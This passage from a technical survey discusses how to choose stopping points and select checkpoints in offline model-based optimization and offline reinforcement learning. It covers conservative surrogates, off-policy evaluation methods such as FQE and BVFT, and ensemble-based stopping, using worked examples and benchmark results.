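### How the ascent leaves the data

Suppose a design is a single number x and its true quality is x − x²/4, which peaks at x = 2. The measured designs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the surrogate is the best-fitting straight line, 0.75x + 0.04. The line is within about 0.04 of the true quality for every measured design, and it ranks them all correctly. The search starts from the best measured design, x = 1, which has a true quality of 0.75. Each gradient step adds 0.75η to x, where η is the step size.

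| Step size η | Steps T | Final x | Predicted quality | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 8.5 | 6.4 | −9.6 |

True quality peaks after 133 steps with the smaller step size and after 27 with the larger one. The surrogate's slope is the same before and after the peak, so the search continues unchanged past it.

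Real designs have dozens or thousands of variables, so the surrogate can be wrong in many more directions. Good designs may also occupy only a thin region of the space, so gradient ascent can end at a poor or even invalid design.

### Step counts in practice

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) introduced the benchmark that most later work uses. Its eight tasks include designing a body for the four-legged robot Ant and finding eight-base DNA sequences that bind a given protein (TF Bind 8). Most tasks withhold the best designs from the optimizer. Scores are scaled so that the worst design in the full dataset gets 0 and the best gets 1, and an optimizer can score above 1.

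Plain gradient ascent took 200 steps from each of the 128 best available designs. On TF Bind 8, the best true score among the 128 results was 0.977, up from 0.439 before optimization. On Ant, it fell from 0.565 to 0.293, so taking no steps would have been better.

The step size can be checked offline, because updates with too large a step fail to raise the surrogate's prediction. Trabucco and colleagues had no such check for the number of steps, T. They used a fixed number and left an offline criterion to future work.

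Other papers fix T at different values. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, took 50 steps on every task. Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, took 200 steps for continuous designs and 100 for discrete ones, following earlier papers.

These step counts mean little without the step sizes. For continuous designs, *Conservative Objective Models* set the step size η to 0.05√d, where d is the number of variables, and Tan and colleagues set it to 0.001. Ant has 60 variables, so η times the number of steps is 19.4 for the former's 50 steps and 0.2 for the latter's 200. The length of the search path is this product times the average length of the gradient. If the average gradient length were 0.5 in both cases, the 50 steps would cover a distance of 9.7 and the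 200 steps only 0.1. For comparison, two randomly chosen designs are typically about √(2 × 60) ≈ 11 apart when every variable has a standard deviation of 1.

How far the design moves also depends on the optimizer. Adam, a popular variant of gradient ascent, divides each variable's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so every variable moves by roughly η per step however small the gradient is. With η = 0.001 and T = 200, each variable could move by about 0.2 and the whole design by 0.2 × √60 ≈ 1.5, about 15 times as far as plain gradient ascent would move it with a gradient of length 0.5.

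Even the surrogate's units affect how far T gradient steps move a design. Multiplying all its predictions by ten leaves the ranking of designs unchanged but makes each step of plain gradient ascent ten times as long. A team that copies T from another paper therefore also has to copy the step size, the optimizer and the scaling of inputs and outputs.

### Training the surrogate on its own ascent points

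*Conservative Objective Models* tries to make the choice of T less important by changing the surrogate. Each training update takes measured designs, runs 50 steps of ascent on the current surrogate, and then lowers the predictions at the end points while raising them on the data. The loss is

½ · (squared error on the data) + α · (average prediction at the end points − average prediction on the data).

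Training adjusts α to keep the difference in the second bracket below 0.5 standard deviations of the measured scores for continuous designs and below 2 for discrete ones. The final search also takes 50 steps, so that it stays in the region where training has lowered the predictions. A team that wanted to search for 200 steps would therefore have to train the surrogate with T = 200 as well.

The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a large enough α keeps the average prediction at the end points at or below the average true quality. But a team without ground truth can't tell whether α is large enough. The limit on the difference doesn't show this, because it compares predictions with each other, not with true scores.

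*Conservative Objective Models* also plots the true score after every step on two tasks. Gradient ascent on an ordinary surrogate produced good designs if stopped at the right step, but their scores soon fell with further steps, while designs optimized against the conservative surrogate kept their scores. These plots are more informative than the benchmark scores below, which compare 50 steps on the conservative surrogate with 200 on an ordinary one, so some of the improvement on Ant could come from the shorter search.

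| Task | Best available design | Plain ascent | Ascent on the lowest of five predictions | Conservative surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (robot body) | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.479 | 0.944 |
| D'Kitty (robot body) | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.889 | 0.949 |
| ChEMBL (molecule) | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.653 | 0.633 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.506 | 0.439 |
| TF Bind 8 (DNA) | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.984 | 0.973 |
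| Hopper (robot controller) | 1.000 | 1.035 | 1.391 | 2.056 |

The scores come from *Design-Bench*. A simpler safeguard is to train five surrogates and run gradient ascent on the lowest of their predictions. This helped on Ant, but the result still scored below the best available design. The conservative surrogate did much better on Ant but lost most of the improvement that plain gradient ascent found on the superconductor task.

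Each score is also the best of 128 candidates, and identifying the best one requires true measurements. On Ant, the median candidate from the conservative surrogate scored 0.519, below the best design the team started with. The median from plain ascent was 0.134.

The stability has not been fully explained. In the paper, raising the limit on the difference made the search more stable. But a higher limit allows higher predictions at the end points, which by the paper's own reasoning should make the search less stable.

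### Learning the step sizes

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Policy-Guided Gradient Search*, keep an ordinary surrogate but learn a policy for choosing step sizes. The policy takes the current design and outputs a separate step size for each variable. A step size can be negative, which reverses the surrogate's gradient for that variable.

The policy is trained on random sequences of 50 designs, drawn from the better designs in the data. For each consecutive pair, the action is the step sizes that would have taken the search from one design to the next, and the reward is the difference between the two measured scores. The training uses a cautious form of offline reinforcement learning, which lowers the estimated value of step sizes that don't appear in the data.

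The learned step sizes shrink as the search proceeds, but performance still depended on the number of steps, T, when Chemingui and colleagues ran the search for longer. If the step sizes had shrunk to zero at the right place, the extra steps would have made no difference.

| Task | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.949 | 0.89 |
| D'Kitty | 0.966 | 0.96 |
| Superconductor | 0.563 | 0.57 |
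| TF Bind 8 | 0.981 | 0.88 |

They attribute the declines to a mismatch with the 50-step sequences used in training. The 50-step results may also be hard to reproduce, since Tan and colleagues report only 0.715 for this method on Ant.

Chemingui and colleagues do use the data alone to choose two other settings: how much of it to build the sequences from and how long to train the policy. For each of 32 combinations, they run the search and estimate the quality of every final design as the average score of the ten most similar measured designs. A neural network trained on the same data determines which designs are similar. They then keep the combination with the highest average estimate.

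A team could compare values of T in the same way, but the estimate can't exceed the best score in the data, so it can't show a real improvement on that score. In the straight-line example, every design beyond x = 1 has the same ten nearest neighbours, so the estimate would be the same after one step as after 200.

### Ranking instead of predicting

A surrogate's errors do no harm if it still ranks every design correctly, so Tan and colleagues asked whether ranking accuracy predicts the outcome of a search better than squared error does. They trained each of five kinds of surrogate eight times and tested them on high-scoring designs held out of the training data.

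The ranking measure is the share of the surrogate's top k designs that are also in the true top k, averaged over all k. A random ranking scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The table shows how well each measure's ordering of the surrogates matched their ordering by final score, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Task | Squared error | Ranking measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.16 | 0.26 |
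| D'Kitty | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Superconductor | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| TF Bind 8 | −0.24 | 0.52 |
| TF Bind 10 | −0.57 | −0.09 |

The ranking measure did better on every task, but its average correlation was only 0.26. A team could calculate it by withholding its own best designs, but it would give only weak guidance on which surrogate to use and none on how many gradient steps to take. The straight line in the earlier example ranks all the measured designs perfectly, yet the search still passes the peak.

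Tan and colleagues also trained surrogates with ranking losses, which penalize putting designs in the wrong order. These losses don't fix the scale of the predictions, so the researchers rescaled the outputs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training data, which let them reuse η and T from earlier work. Their two main versions had the best average ranks among 22 methods on five tasks, and the better one scored 0.949 on Ant.

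The ranking loss accounts for little of that score. When Tan and colleagues replaced squared error with the same loss in the plain ascent baseline, its score on Ant rose only from 0.273 to 0.280. Most of the difference must come from other parts of their method, such as how it builds lists of designs for training or how far its search moves.

### Limiting the distance from the data

A team could also stop when the design has moved a set distance r from its starting point. Unlike a step count, this limit has the same meaning for every step size and optimizer. If the starting design has quality y and true quality can't change by more than L per unit of distance, the final design has a quality of at least y − L·r. The limit therefore bounds how much quality can be lost, but it doesn't identify the distance at which true quality is highest.

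The cap is useful only if L is small, and in some tasks it isn't. *Design-Bench* shows that a slight change in the angle of one leg can sharply reduce D'Kitty's performance. It also notes that the best designs usually lie at the edge of the data or beyond it, so a tight limit would exclude them.

Another way to stay near the data is to fit a generative model to the measured designs and search among its samples. One method that does this, CbAS, scored 0.876 on Ant, three times as much as plain ascent. On Hopper, where a design is the 5,126 weights of a neural network, it scored only 0.141, far below the best available design. Distance from the data is itself hard to model with so many variables.

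### When plain ascent did better than expected

Plain gradient ascent can work well. In *Regulatory DNA Sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) designed DNA sequences to increase gene activity in human cells. Gradient ascent worked well, although they had expected it to find sequences whose activity the surrogate overestimated. In one test, they trained the surrogate only on sequences below the 60th percentile of measured activity. The 16 best designs for each of three cell types still averaged between 0.48 and 0.59, above the full dataset's 90th percentile of about 0.45.

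Of six optimization methods, gradient ascent had the highest average score for liver cells (0.59), the second lowest for blood cells (0.52) and the lowest for nerve cells (0.48). These scores come from another model whose training data included the surrogate's, so the two models may share some mistakes.

The stopping point still mattered. In a run with a surrogate trained on sequences up to the 95th percentile, the other model's score for the designed sequences rose sharply and then fell, while the surrogate's predictions kept increasing. Yang and colleagues don't know why the decline wasn't worse, but suggest it may depend on the distribution of these DNA data.

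A more visible warning appeared in a run that used reinforcement learning on yeast DNA. Near round 80, the surrogate's score jumped suddenly, while the other model's score spiked and then declined. A jump like this could be a reason to stop, but it was seen in only one run, and in the gradient ascent runs the surrogate's score rose steadily even while the other model's score declined.

### When the data can support a search at all

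Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, ask when a fixed dataset can identify good designs. They call a design near-optimal if its true quality is within ε of the best possible. They measure the surrogate's error as the probability that it ranks a random near-optimal design no higher than a random worse one.

Their upper bound on this error is a sum of several terms, including the ranking error on the training data and terms that depend on the surrogate's flexibility and the number of measurements. The term they emphasize is proportional to the average distance between the near-optimal designs and the data. Adding measurements reduces this distance only if the newly measured designs are closer to the near-optimal ones than the existing data is.

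Lyu and colleagues conclude that offline optimization is fundamentally unreliable when the best designs are far from the data. The bound doesn't prove this, because the actual error can be small even when its upper limit is large. One of their own experiments shows that extrapolation can succeed. They trained surrogates on the worst 60% of points sampled from a standard two-variable test function with three peaks. A surrogate trained with their ranking method recovered all three peaks, while one trained on squared error did not. The ranking error still increased with distance from the data, as the theory suggests.

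A team can't use the theory to choose T, because it assumes that the search reaches the surrogate's maximum, which early stopping is meant to prevent. Lyu and colleagues leave the path of the search to future work. A team also can't calculate the key distance without knowing where the near-optimal designs are. In their benchmark experiments, Lyu and colleagues reuse the step sizes and step counts of earlier papers.

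### Whether any method chooses T without the true scores

None of these methods calculates T from the measured data. Using a fixed T = 50 on a new task requires no true scores, but the evidence that it works comes from true scores on the benchmark. Researchers have developed and compared their methods on largely the same few tasks, so those who never tune T on true scores can still choose a value that suits those tasks because earlier work used it. Rescaling the variables makes such a value easier to reuse on other tasks, but a new surrogate's errors may still differ from those of the earlier surrogates.

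A team could try to test the search on its own data by withholding the best designs, training the surrogate on the rest and looking up the true scores of the designs that gradient ascent reaches. This works for TF Bind 8, where the full dataset contains a measurement of every possible sequence. In most problems, the ascent ends at designs that nobody has measured, so the team has no true scores to look up.

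If the team can measure a batch of candidates at the end, it doesn't have to commit to one value of T. For instance, it could search from 32 starting points and keep the designs from steps 10, 25, 50 and 100 of each search, instead of searching from 128 starting points and keeping only the designs from step 50. The final measurements would then show which step count worked best, though the team would have tried fewer starting points.

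## How can a policy or checkpoint be chosen from logged data alone?

Offline reinforcement learning, which uses only recorded data, usually produces many candidate policies. A team saves checkpoints during training and may retrain with other algorithms, network sizes or learning rates. It then has to pick one policy without running any of them, because a trial on a robot or a patient can be slow, expensive or dangerous.

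Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that most work on offline reinforcement learning reports results for the best settings, which the researchers found by running the policies in the real environment. For example, the developers of conservative Q-learning (CQL), a popular offline algorithm, built it on algorithms already tuned for the same environments and chose the step size by checking how well the learned policies performed there. These scores show how good the best policy is, but not whether a team with only logged data could have found it.

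Off-policy evaluation uses data collected by one policy to estimate the return another policy would earn, as measured by the logged rewards. If those rewards are a poor proxy, even a perfect estimate will be high for a policy that exploits them. Off-policy evaluation can therefore expose a policy that exploits errors in its value function or dynamics model, but not one that exploits the reward itself.

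### Estimating a return from another policy's data

Importance sampling reweights the recorded trajectories. Let π_b be the behaviour policy, which collected the data, and let G_i be the total discounted reward of trajectory i. The estimated return of a new policy π is the average of w_i·G_i over all recorded trajectories, where

w_i = Π π(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t)

and the product runs over the steps of trajectory i. A trajectory that π would produce twice as often as π_b counts twice. The estimate is correct on average if π_b sometimes takes every action that π would take, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose π_b picks one of two actions at random at each step, while π always picks the first:

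- Over 10 steps, one recorded trajectory in 1,024 counts, with a weight of 1,024.
- Over 50 steps, one in about 10^15 counts, with a weight of about 10^15.

All other trajectories have zero weight, so with 50 steps, any dataset of ordinary size would almost certainly give an estimate of zero.

A variant avoids the long product by weighting individual rewards instead of whole trajectories. Each weight is the ratio of how often π visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. A network has to learn these ratios, which is a difficult optimization problem. Another approach runs the policy in a learned dynamics model and adds up the predicted rewards, but the model's errors compound over long rollouts, as described above.

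Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) needs neither action probabilities nor a dynamics model. It learns a value function Q(s, a) for one fixed policy π:

1. Start with an untrained network Q.
2. Draw a recorded transition: state s, action a, reward r and next state s′.
3. Compute the target r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′)), using the action that π would take in s′ and not the one in the data.
4. Move Q(s, a) towards the target.
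5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then average Q(s₀, π(s₀)) over the recorded starting states s₀.

Many offline algorithms train with almost the same update as FQE, but they also change the policy, which moves towards actions that the value function overrates. FQE avoids this because it keeps the policy fixed. However, if the data contain nothing like the action π(s′) in state s′, no target ever corrects Q(s′, π(s′)), and its error spreads to earlier states, as in the corridor example.

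### Why a small Bellman error can mislead

A value function Q is exactly right for π if, for every state and action, Q(s, a) equals the average of r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′)) over the possible outcomes. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides. Choosing the candidate with the smallest error on held-out transitions would resemble ordinary validation, but most state-action pairs occur only once in the data, so a team sees a single outcome and not the average. The difference for one outcome is the temporal-difference (TD) error. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, give the relation between the two:

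average squared TD error = average squared Bellman error + average variance of r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′)).

The variance depends on Q, so it can reverse the ranking. Suppose each episode moves from a start state to a good or a bad state with equal probability, then ends with a reward of 10 or 0. There is no discounting.

| Candidate | Start | Good state | Bad state | Average squared TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
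| Correct values | 5 | 10 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Compressed values | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

The correct values have a TD error of magnitude 5 on every first step, because the outcome is always better or worse than its average. The compressed values are wrong, but they have half the squared TD error because the values of the two outcomes are closer together.

Even an exact Bellman error would measure the quality of the value function, not of the policy. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of a value function that is 100 times the optimal one. It ranks all actions correctly and so yields an optimal policy, but its Bellman error is huge. A noisy copy of the optimal value function has a smaller error and may yield a worse policy. Values also tend to be small early in training, and small values have small errors. This is probably why a method based on Bellman errors tended to choose early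 checkpoints on the Atari game Breakout.

### Ranking policies by estimated value

As with surrogates for designs, accurate ranking matters more than accurate values. In this invented example, estimator A is wrong by 100 every time and estimator B is never wrong by more than 6:

| Checkpoint | True return | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 150 | 55 |
| 2 | 60 | 160 | 54 |
| 3 | 40 | 140 | 45 |

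Estimator A selects the best checkpoint, while B selects checkpoint 1 and loses 10. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which concerns healthcare, therefore omits the usual squared-error measure and reports rank correlation and regret@k instead. Rank correlation compares the order of the estimates with the order of the true returns, and equals 1 when they match perfectly. Regret@k is the true return of the best candidate minus the highest true return among the k candidates with the highest estimates.

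An estimator with a high rank correlation can still choose a bad checkpoint. If it puts 99 of 100 checkpoints in the right order but places the worst one first, the rank correlation is still 0.94. Deploying its top choice would give the worst policy, although a team that could try the top two would find the best.

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained 256 policies for each of several simulated control tasks, varying the algorithm, the network, the learning rate and the number of training steps. They ran every policy for 100 episodes to find its true return. Of the three algorithms, behavioural cloning copies the recorded actions, CRR copies them but favours those with high estimated values, and D4PG maximizes its value function without constraining the policy to stay close to the data.

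The value functions from training overestimated nearly every policy, especially those trained with D4PG. On some humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies appeared to be the best but were actually the worst. Re-evaluating the policies with FQE greatly reduced the overestimates. With FQE, the rank correlation for behavioural cloning and CRR was above 0.9 on most tasks, and the regret among the top five was often close to zero. For D4PG on the humanoid tasks, the correlation remained quite low. FQE thus worked best for policies that stayed close to the data and worst for those optimized most freely against their value function, which are also the most likely to be overoptimized.

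Paine and colleagues also ranked the policies by average TD error, which worked poorly. Ranking by estimated value at the starting states worked slightly better than ranking by estimated value over all recorded states.

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced DOPE, a standard test of such methods. Each task has between 10 and 96 policies, many of them saved at successive stages of a training run, so the benchmark largely tests the choice of a checkpoint. One half of the benchmark uses broad data and policies trained on that data. The other half uses narrower sources, such as human demonstrations, and policies trained separately, which are less likely to visit the states in the data. DOPE measures each policy's true return over at least 1,000 episodes, far more than most teams could run on a physical system.

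FQE has often done well in such comparisons. But *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2021) concludes from the DOPE results and another study that no existing estimator was reliable across tasks and datasets. Later estimators have improved on these. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) describes one, which uses a learned dynamics model called the energy-based transition model, as far ahead of earlier methods on DOPE.

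FQE can also work as a practical stopping rule. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *120 Minutes and a Laptop*, train mobile robots to find the place shown in a photograph. Collecting the data, training the policy and deploying it take under two hours in total, which leaves little time to test checkpoints on the robot. Instead, they run FQE on the saved checkpoints and deploy the one with the highest estimate. In simulation, the estimates tracked the true success rates. The conditions were favourable for FQE because the robot had collected its data with random movements designed to cover as many positions and actions as possible, and training lightly penalised departures from the recorded actions.

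### Choosing the evaluator

FQE's own settings, such as the size of its network, affect the ranking. Paine and colleagues used default settings and found that the number of FQE updates made little difference in most of the cases they checked, but they left open how to choose the other settings. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a chicken-and-egg situation, because the evaluator must itself be tuned before it can be used to tune training.

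Their method, BVFT, compares the candidates' value functions in pairs. It puts two transitions in the same group if each candidate gives them roughly equal values. Within each group it averages the targets r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), which cancels much of the randomness that distorts the squared TD error. A candidate's score is the largest discrepancy between its values and these averages over all its pairings, and BVFT selects the candidate with the lowest score. In the example with the good and bad states, all first steps fall into one group, whose average target is 5 for both candidates. The correct values therefore have no discrepancy, while the compressed ones are off by 2.5 in the good and bad states.

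The remaining setting is how similar two values must be to count as the same. If the groups are too small, they hold one transition each and the score becomes the ordinary squared TD error. If they are too large, they mix transitions with different true values. Both usually raise the score, so Zhang and Jiang try several group sizes and keep the one with the lowest score.

On five Atari games, BVFT ranked policies about as well with 50,000 transitions as FQE did with a million. On simulated robots, no method without settings to tune, including BVFT, consistently beat a random ranking. BVFT needs at least one candidate with a nearly correct value function, and in these algorithms the policy often settles long before its value function does. Zhang and Jiang therefore ran FQE with several settings on every policy and used a version of BVFT to choose among the results. This matched or beat the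 best single FQE setting, which a team would not have known in advance.

IBES, a method from Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, avoids the circularity differently, by training an extra network to predict each candidate's TD error from the state and action. The network can't predict the random part of the TD error, so it learns to estimate the Bellman error. Because the prediction targets are fixed, the team can choose the network's size by ordinary validation on held-out transitions. But like all Bellman-error methods, IBES works only if some candidate has a nearly optimal value function, which a team usually can't check offline.

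In two small control tasks, IBES failed when a poor value function had a small Bellman error, and FQE failed when it greatly overestimated one policy's value. Using FQE to select ten candidates and IBES to choose among them worked better than either alone. FQE's top ten usually included good policies even when its first choice was bad, and the FQE step removed many of the poor policies that could have misled IBES.

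The method of van der Laan and colleagues, pairwise Bellman validation, needs no extra network. It chooses among several value functions for the same policy, for instance those from FQE runs with different settings. For candidates Q_i and Q_j, it computes

score of i against j = |average of (Q_i − Q_j)·δ_i| − penalty,

where δ_i is the TD error of Q_i on a held-out transition and the penalty grows with the square of Q_i − Q_j. Each candidate keeps its highest score over all opponents, and the candidate whose highest score is lowest wins. If Q_j is correct, then Q_i − Q_j is the actual error of Q_i, and the average product is large when the TD errors follow it. The TD error isn't squared, so its random ups and downs cancel. Before the penalty, the compressed values in the example score 3.125 against the correct ones, which score zero.

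A team with 20 checkpoints and five FQE settings would have to run FQE 100 times, hold a five-way tournament for each checkpoint, and compare the 20 winning estimates. In experiments on Hopper and DOPE tasks, the method was competitive with an earlier tournament and often more accurate on Hopper. The earlier tournament's guarantees weaken when candidates are nearly proportional to each other, which can happen when their settings are similar. The new guarantees avoid this problem but require a technical condition on how the policy's transitions relate to the data. A second version drops the condition but needs an estimate of how often the policy visits each state-action pair, and that estimate can also be wrong.

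### Is choosing easier than measuring?

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, choosing the better of two policies takes about as much data as estimating a policy's return, even though the choice only requires ranking them. Suppose a method can always pick the better of two policies, and a team wants to use it to estimate the return of a policy π, which lies between 0 and 100. The team adds an imaginary first step with two options, one that ends the episode with a fixed reward r and one that continues with π. The method's choice shows whether the return of π is above or below r. If the team starts with r = 50 and halves the remaining range after each choice, seven choices determine the return to within 1. Any reliable selection method can therefore be used to estimate returns, so it must need about as much data as estimation does.

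For tasks with A actions and H steps, they show that the number of recorded episodes needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as A^(H−1)/ε², where ε is the acceptable loss in return. With two actions and 50 steps, A^(H−1) is about 6 × 10^14. No method can therefore avoid the exponential data requirement in the importance sampling example without further assumptions.

Choosing can still be easier in some cases. If all the candidates are equally good, any choice is right, even though their common return may be hard to measure. FQE also needs far less data than in the worst case if the data cover what every candidate does and its network can represent their values, though a large dataset guarantees neither condition.

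### Stopping at the peak of the Q-values

Kumar and colleagues don't estimate returns at all. Their rule selects a checkpoint within a single run of CQL from the trend in its value estimates, or Q-values. CQL minimizes

½ · (average squared TD error) + α · (average Q on the policy's actions − average Q on the recorded actions).

Like the conservative surrogate described earlier, this method lowers the value estimates that the optimizer would exploit and raises those for actions in the data. The stopping rule tracks the average Q-value of the recorded actions. If that average rises and later falls, the team should keep the last checkpoint at the peak.

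With a small dataset and many training steps, CQL lowers the values of the policy's preferred actions too much, and the low values spread through the targets to the recorded actions. The recorded actions then tend to look best, so the policy drifts back towards copying the data. In the usual overoptimization, by contrast, estimated values keep rising as the policy moves away from the data. If α is too small to prevent this rise, the Q-values may never fall, and the rule gives no signal. Kumar and colleagues therefore also monitor the two terms of the loss, since a large value in either can mean that the estimates are wrong for other reasons.

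In simulated tasks, the rule chose checkpoints close to the best. Kumar and colleagues then trained a real robot arm to pick up an object and place it in a tray, using 200 recorded attempts, 35% of which had succeeded. The Q-values rose and fell, and the rule selected epoch 50.

| Training | Epoch 50 | Epoch 75 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
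| CQL with a regularizer | 3 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Nine trials are too few to distinguish 7 successes from 4 with any confidence, though the drop to 2 is harder to attribute to chance. Kumar and colleagues also allow the rule to select the checkpoint just after the peak when the policy learns more slowly than the value function, and epoch 50 was such a checkpoint. With a regularizer that limits how much detail the value network can use, the Q-values levelled off instead of falling. The three later checkpoints all did well, so the exact stopping point mattered less.

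The rule compares checkpoints from the same run. Comparing average Q-values across runs with different settings is much less reliable. Zhang and Jiang found that choosing the candidate with the highest average worked well on some tasks and failed badly on others. Results were similar on Atari with candidates trained by CQL.

### When a team can try a few finished policies

Many teams can afford a few real trials once training is over, even if they can't check the policy throughout a run. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, argue that papers should report results as a function of this budget, the number B of finished policies that a team can run. If it picks them at random from N policies with true returns V_1 to V_N, sorted from worst to best, the expected return of the best one is

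Σ V_i · [(i/N)^B − ((i − 1)/N)^B].

The bracket is the probability that policy i is the best of the B picks. For three policies with returns of 0, 50 and 100, the expected best return is 50 with one pick and 72 with two. The paper prints an extra factor of 1/N, apparently by mistake. The formula allows the same policy to be picked twice, so its estimate is slightly too low when B is close to N.

The budget can change which algorithm looks best. This table shows results for the Hopper robot from published data that Kurenkov and Kolesnikov reanalysed. PLAS is an offline algorithm that keeps its actions close to those in the data.

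| Algorithm | Policies trained | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 4 | B = 8 | Best of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,057 | – | – | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| PLAS | 15 | 1,475 | 1,833 | 2,096 | 2,316 | 2,507 |

With four or fewer trials, a team would do at least as well with behavioural cloning as with CQL, although a paper that reported only each method's best policy would show CQL far ahead. That comparison also favours CQL because CQL had 30 attempts and behavioural cloning had only three.

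Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also compared ways of choosing which policies to try. No method was best everywhere, and random choice was sometimes competitive with FQE, especially with a small budget. Choosing the policies whose actions differed least from the recorded ones often worked reasonably well. This avoids the policies that are hardest to evaluate, but tends to exclude those that improve most on the data. Their measure reflects only the best policy found, so it leaves out any harm a bad policy could do during its trial. They warn against relying on it in areas such as healthcare.

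A team can use its trials more efficiently by choosing which policy to run next based on the results so far. This resembles a bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. A common solution is to add a margin for uncertainty to each candidate's average and try the candidate with the highest total. For example, if one policy has succeeded in 12 of 20 trials and another in 2 of 4, a margin of two standard errors gives totals of 82% and 100%. The team would therefore run the second policy next, despite its lower average.

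*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) extends this idea to policies that keep learning during their trials. The method fits a straight line to each policy's recent results to forecast its performance, and switches when another policy's forecast has a higher upper limit. On simulated robot tasks, this did better than fine-tuning a single policy or dividing the budget equally among policies. The method keeps the best version found, which may not be the latest, because fine-tuning sometimes made a policy worse.

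Since only the best result counts, the policy with the highest average isn't always the right one to try first. In one of their examples, each round of fine-tuning can produce either a safe policy, worth 1 with 90% probability and otherwise 0, or a risky one, worth 3 or 2 with 10% probability each and otherwise 0. With three rounds available, the best plan starts with the risky option, although its average is 0.5 against 0.9, because two rounds remain to get the 1. However, the expected advantage over starting with the safe option is only about 0.006.

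### When the data don't cover the candidates

An estimator can have large errors and still rank two policies correctly if the errors are similar enough. Its overestimate of the worse policy must exceed its overestimate of the better one by less than the true difference in their returns. Overoptimization tends to break this condition because later checkpoints are further from the data and the estimator overestimates them more. Checkpoints close together in a run may have similar errors, but their true returns may also be similar, so a small difference in the errors can reverse their order.

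Logged data may not be enough to rank a candidate that does something absent from the data. Suppose a delivery robot's logs contain no left turn at a certain junction, and one checkpoint turns left there while another goes straight on. The left turn could lead to a shortcut or a flight of stairs, and the logs are equally consistent with both. Any method that ranks one checkpoint above the other relies on an assumption about the left turn, which may come from a network's tendency to give similar actions similar values.

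The methods need different kinds of coverage. Importance sampling needs a behaviour policy that at least occasionally takes every action the candidate would take. FQE needs data on the states and actions each candidate would reach. IBES also needs data on those an optimal policy would reach, which may be much harder to get when the data come from poor policies.

A large dataset doesn't guarantee reliable selection. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues sampled a million transitions from each of two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest. They trained CQL policies on half of each sample and used the other half to choose among the policies. The transitions came from different stages of another agent's training, which should have made them varied. Neither FQE nor IBES consistently beat a random choice, and the FQE results varied greatly between runs.

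Sometimes knowledge about the system can fill a gap in the data. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026) train a policy that holds buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced, and choose its settings by the value estimates during training. Their GPS records from a bus route in Chengdu contain no deliberate holds, so the researchers treat random travel delays as holds. The records can support the choice of settings only because a bus delayed by traffic affects the buses behind it much as a held bus would. In tests based on the real bus data, the resulting policy performed about as well as one tuned through direct interaction.

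## Can models kept out of the optimization show when to stop?

A team that optimizes a policy against one learned model can train other models and track their scores too. If the other models make different mistakes from the first, their scores should stop rising once the policy's gains come only from exploiting the first model's errors. How well this works depends on how different the mistakes are and on whether the team keeps the other models out of the policy's training.

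### Stopping when an ensemble no longer agrees

The ME-TRPO algorithm of Kurutach and colleagues uses several learned dynamics models to decide when to stop updating a policy. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment for 3,000 steps (6,000 for a humanoid robot) and add the results to the data.
2. Train every network in the ensemble on the same data. The networks differ only in their initial weights and in the order of the training examples.
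3. Update the policy on simulated trajectories, choosing one of the networks at random for every step.
4. After every five updates, estimate the policy's return in each network and count the networks in which it has improved. Continue with step 3 while their share is above 70%. If the share stays below that for 25 updates, go back to step 1.

With five networks, the policy has to improve in at least four. Suppose an update makes no real difference, so each network has an even chance of showing an improvement. If the networks err independently, at least four will show an improvement 19% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure is 50%, no better than with a single network.

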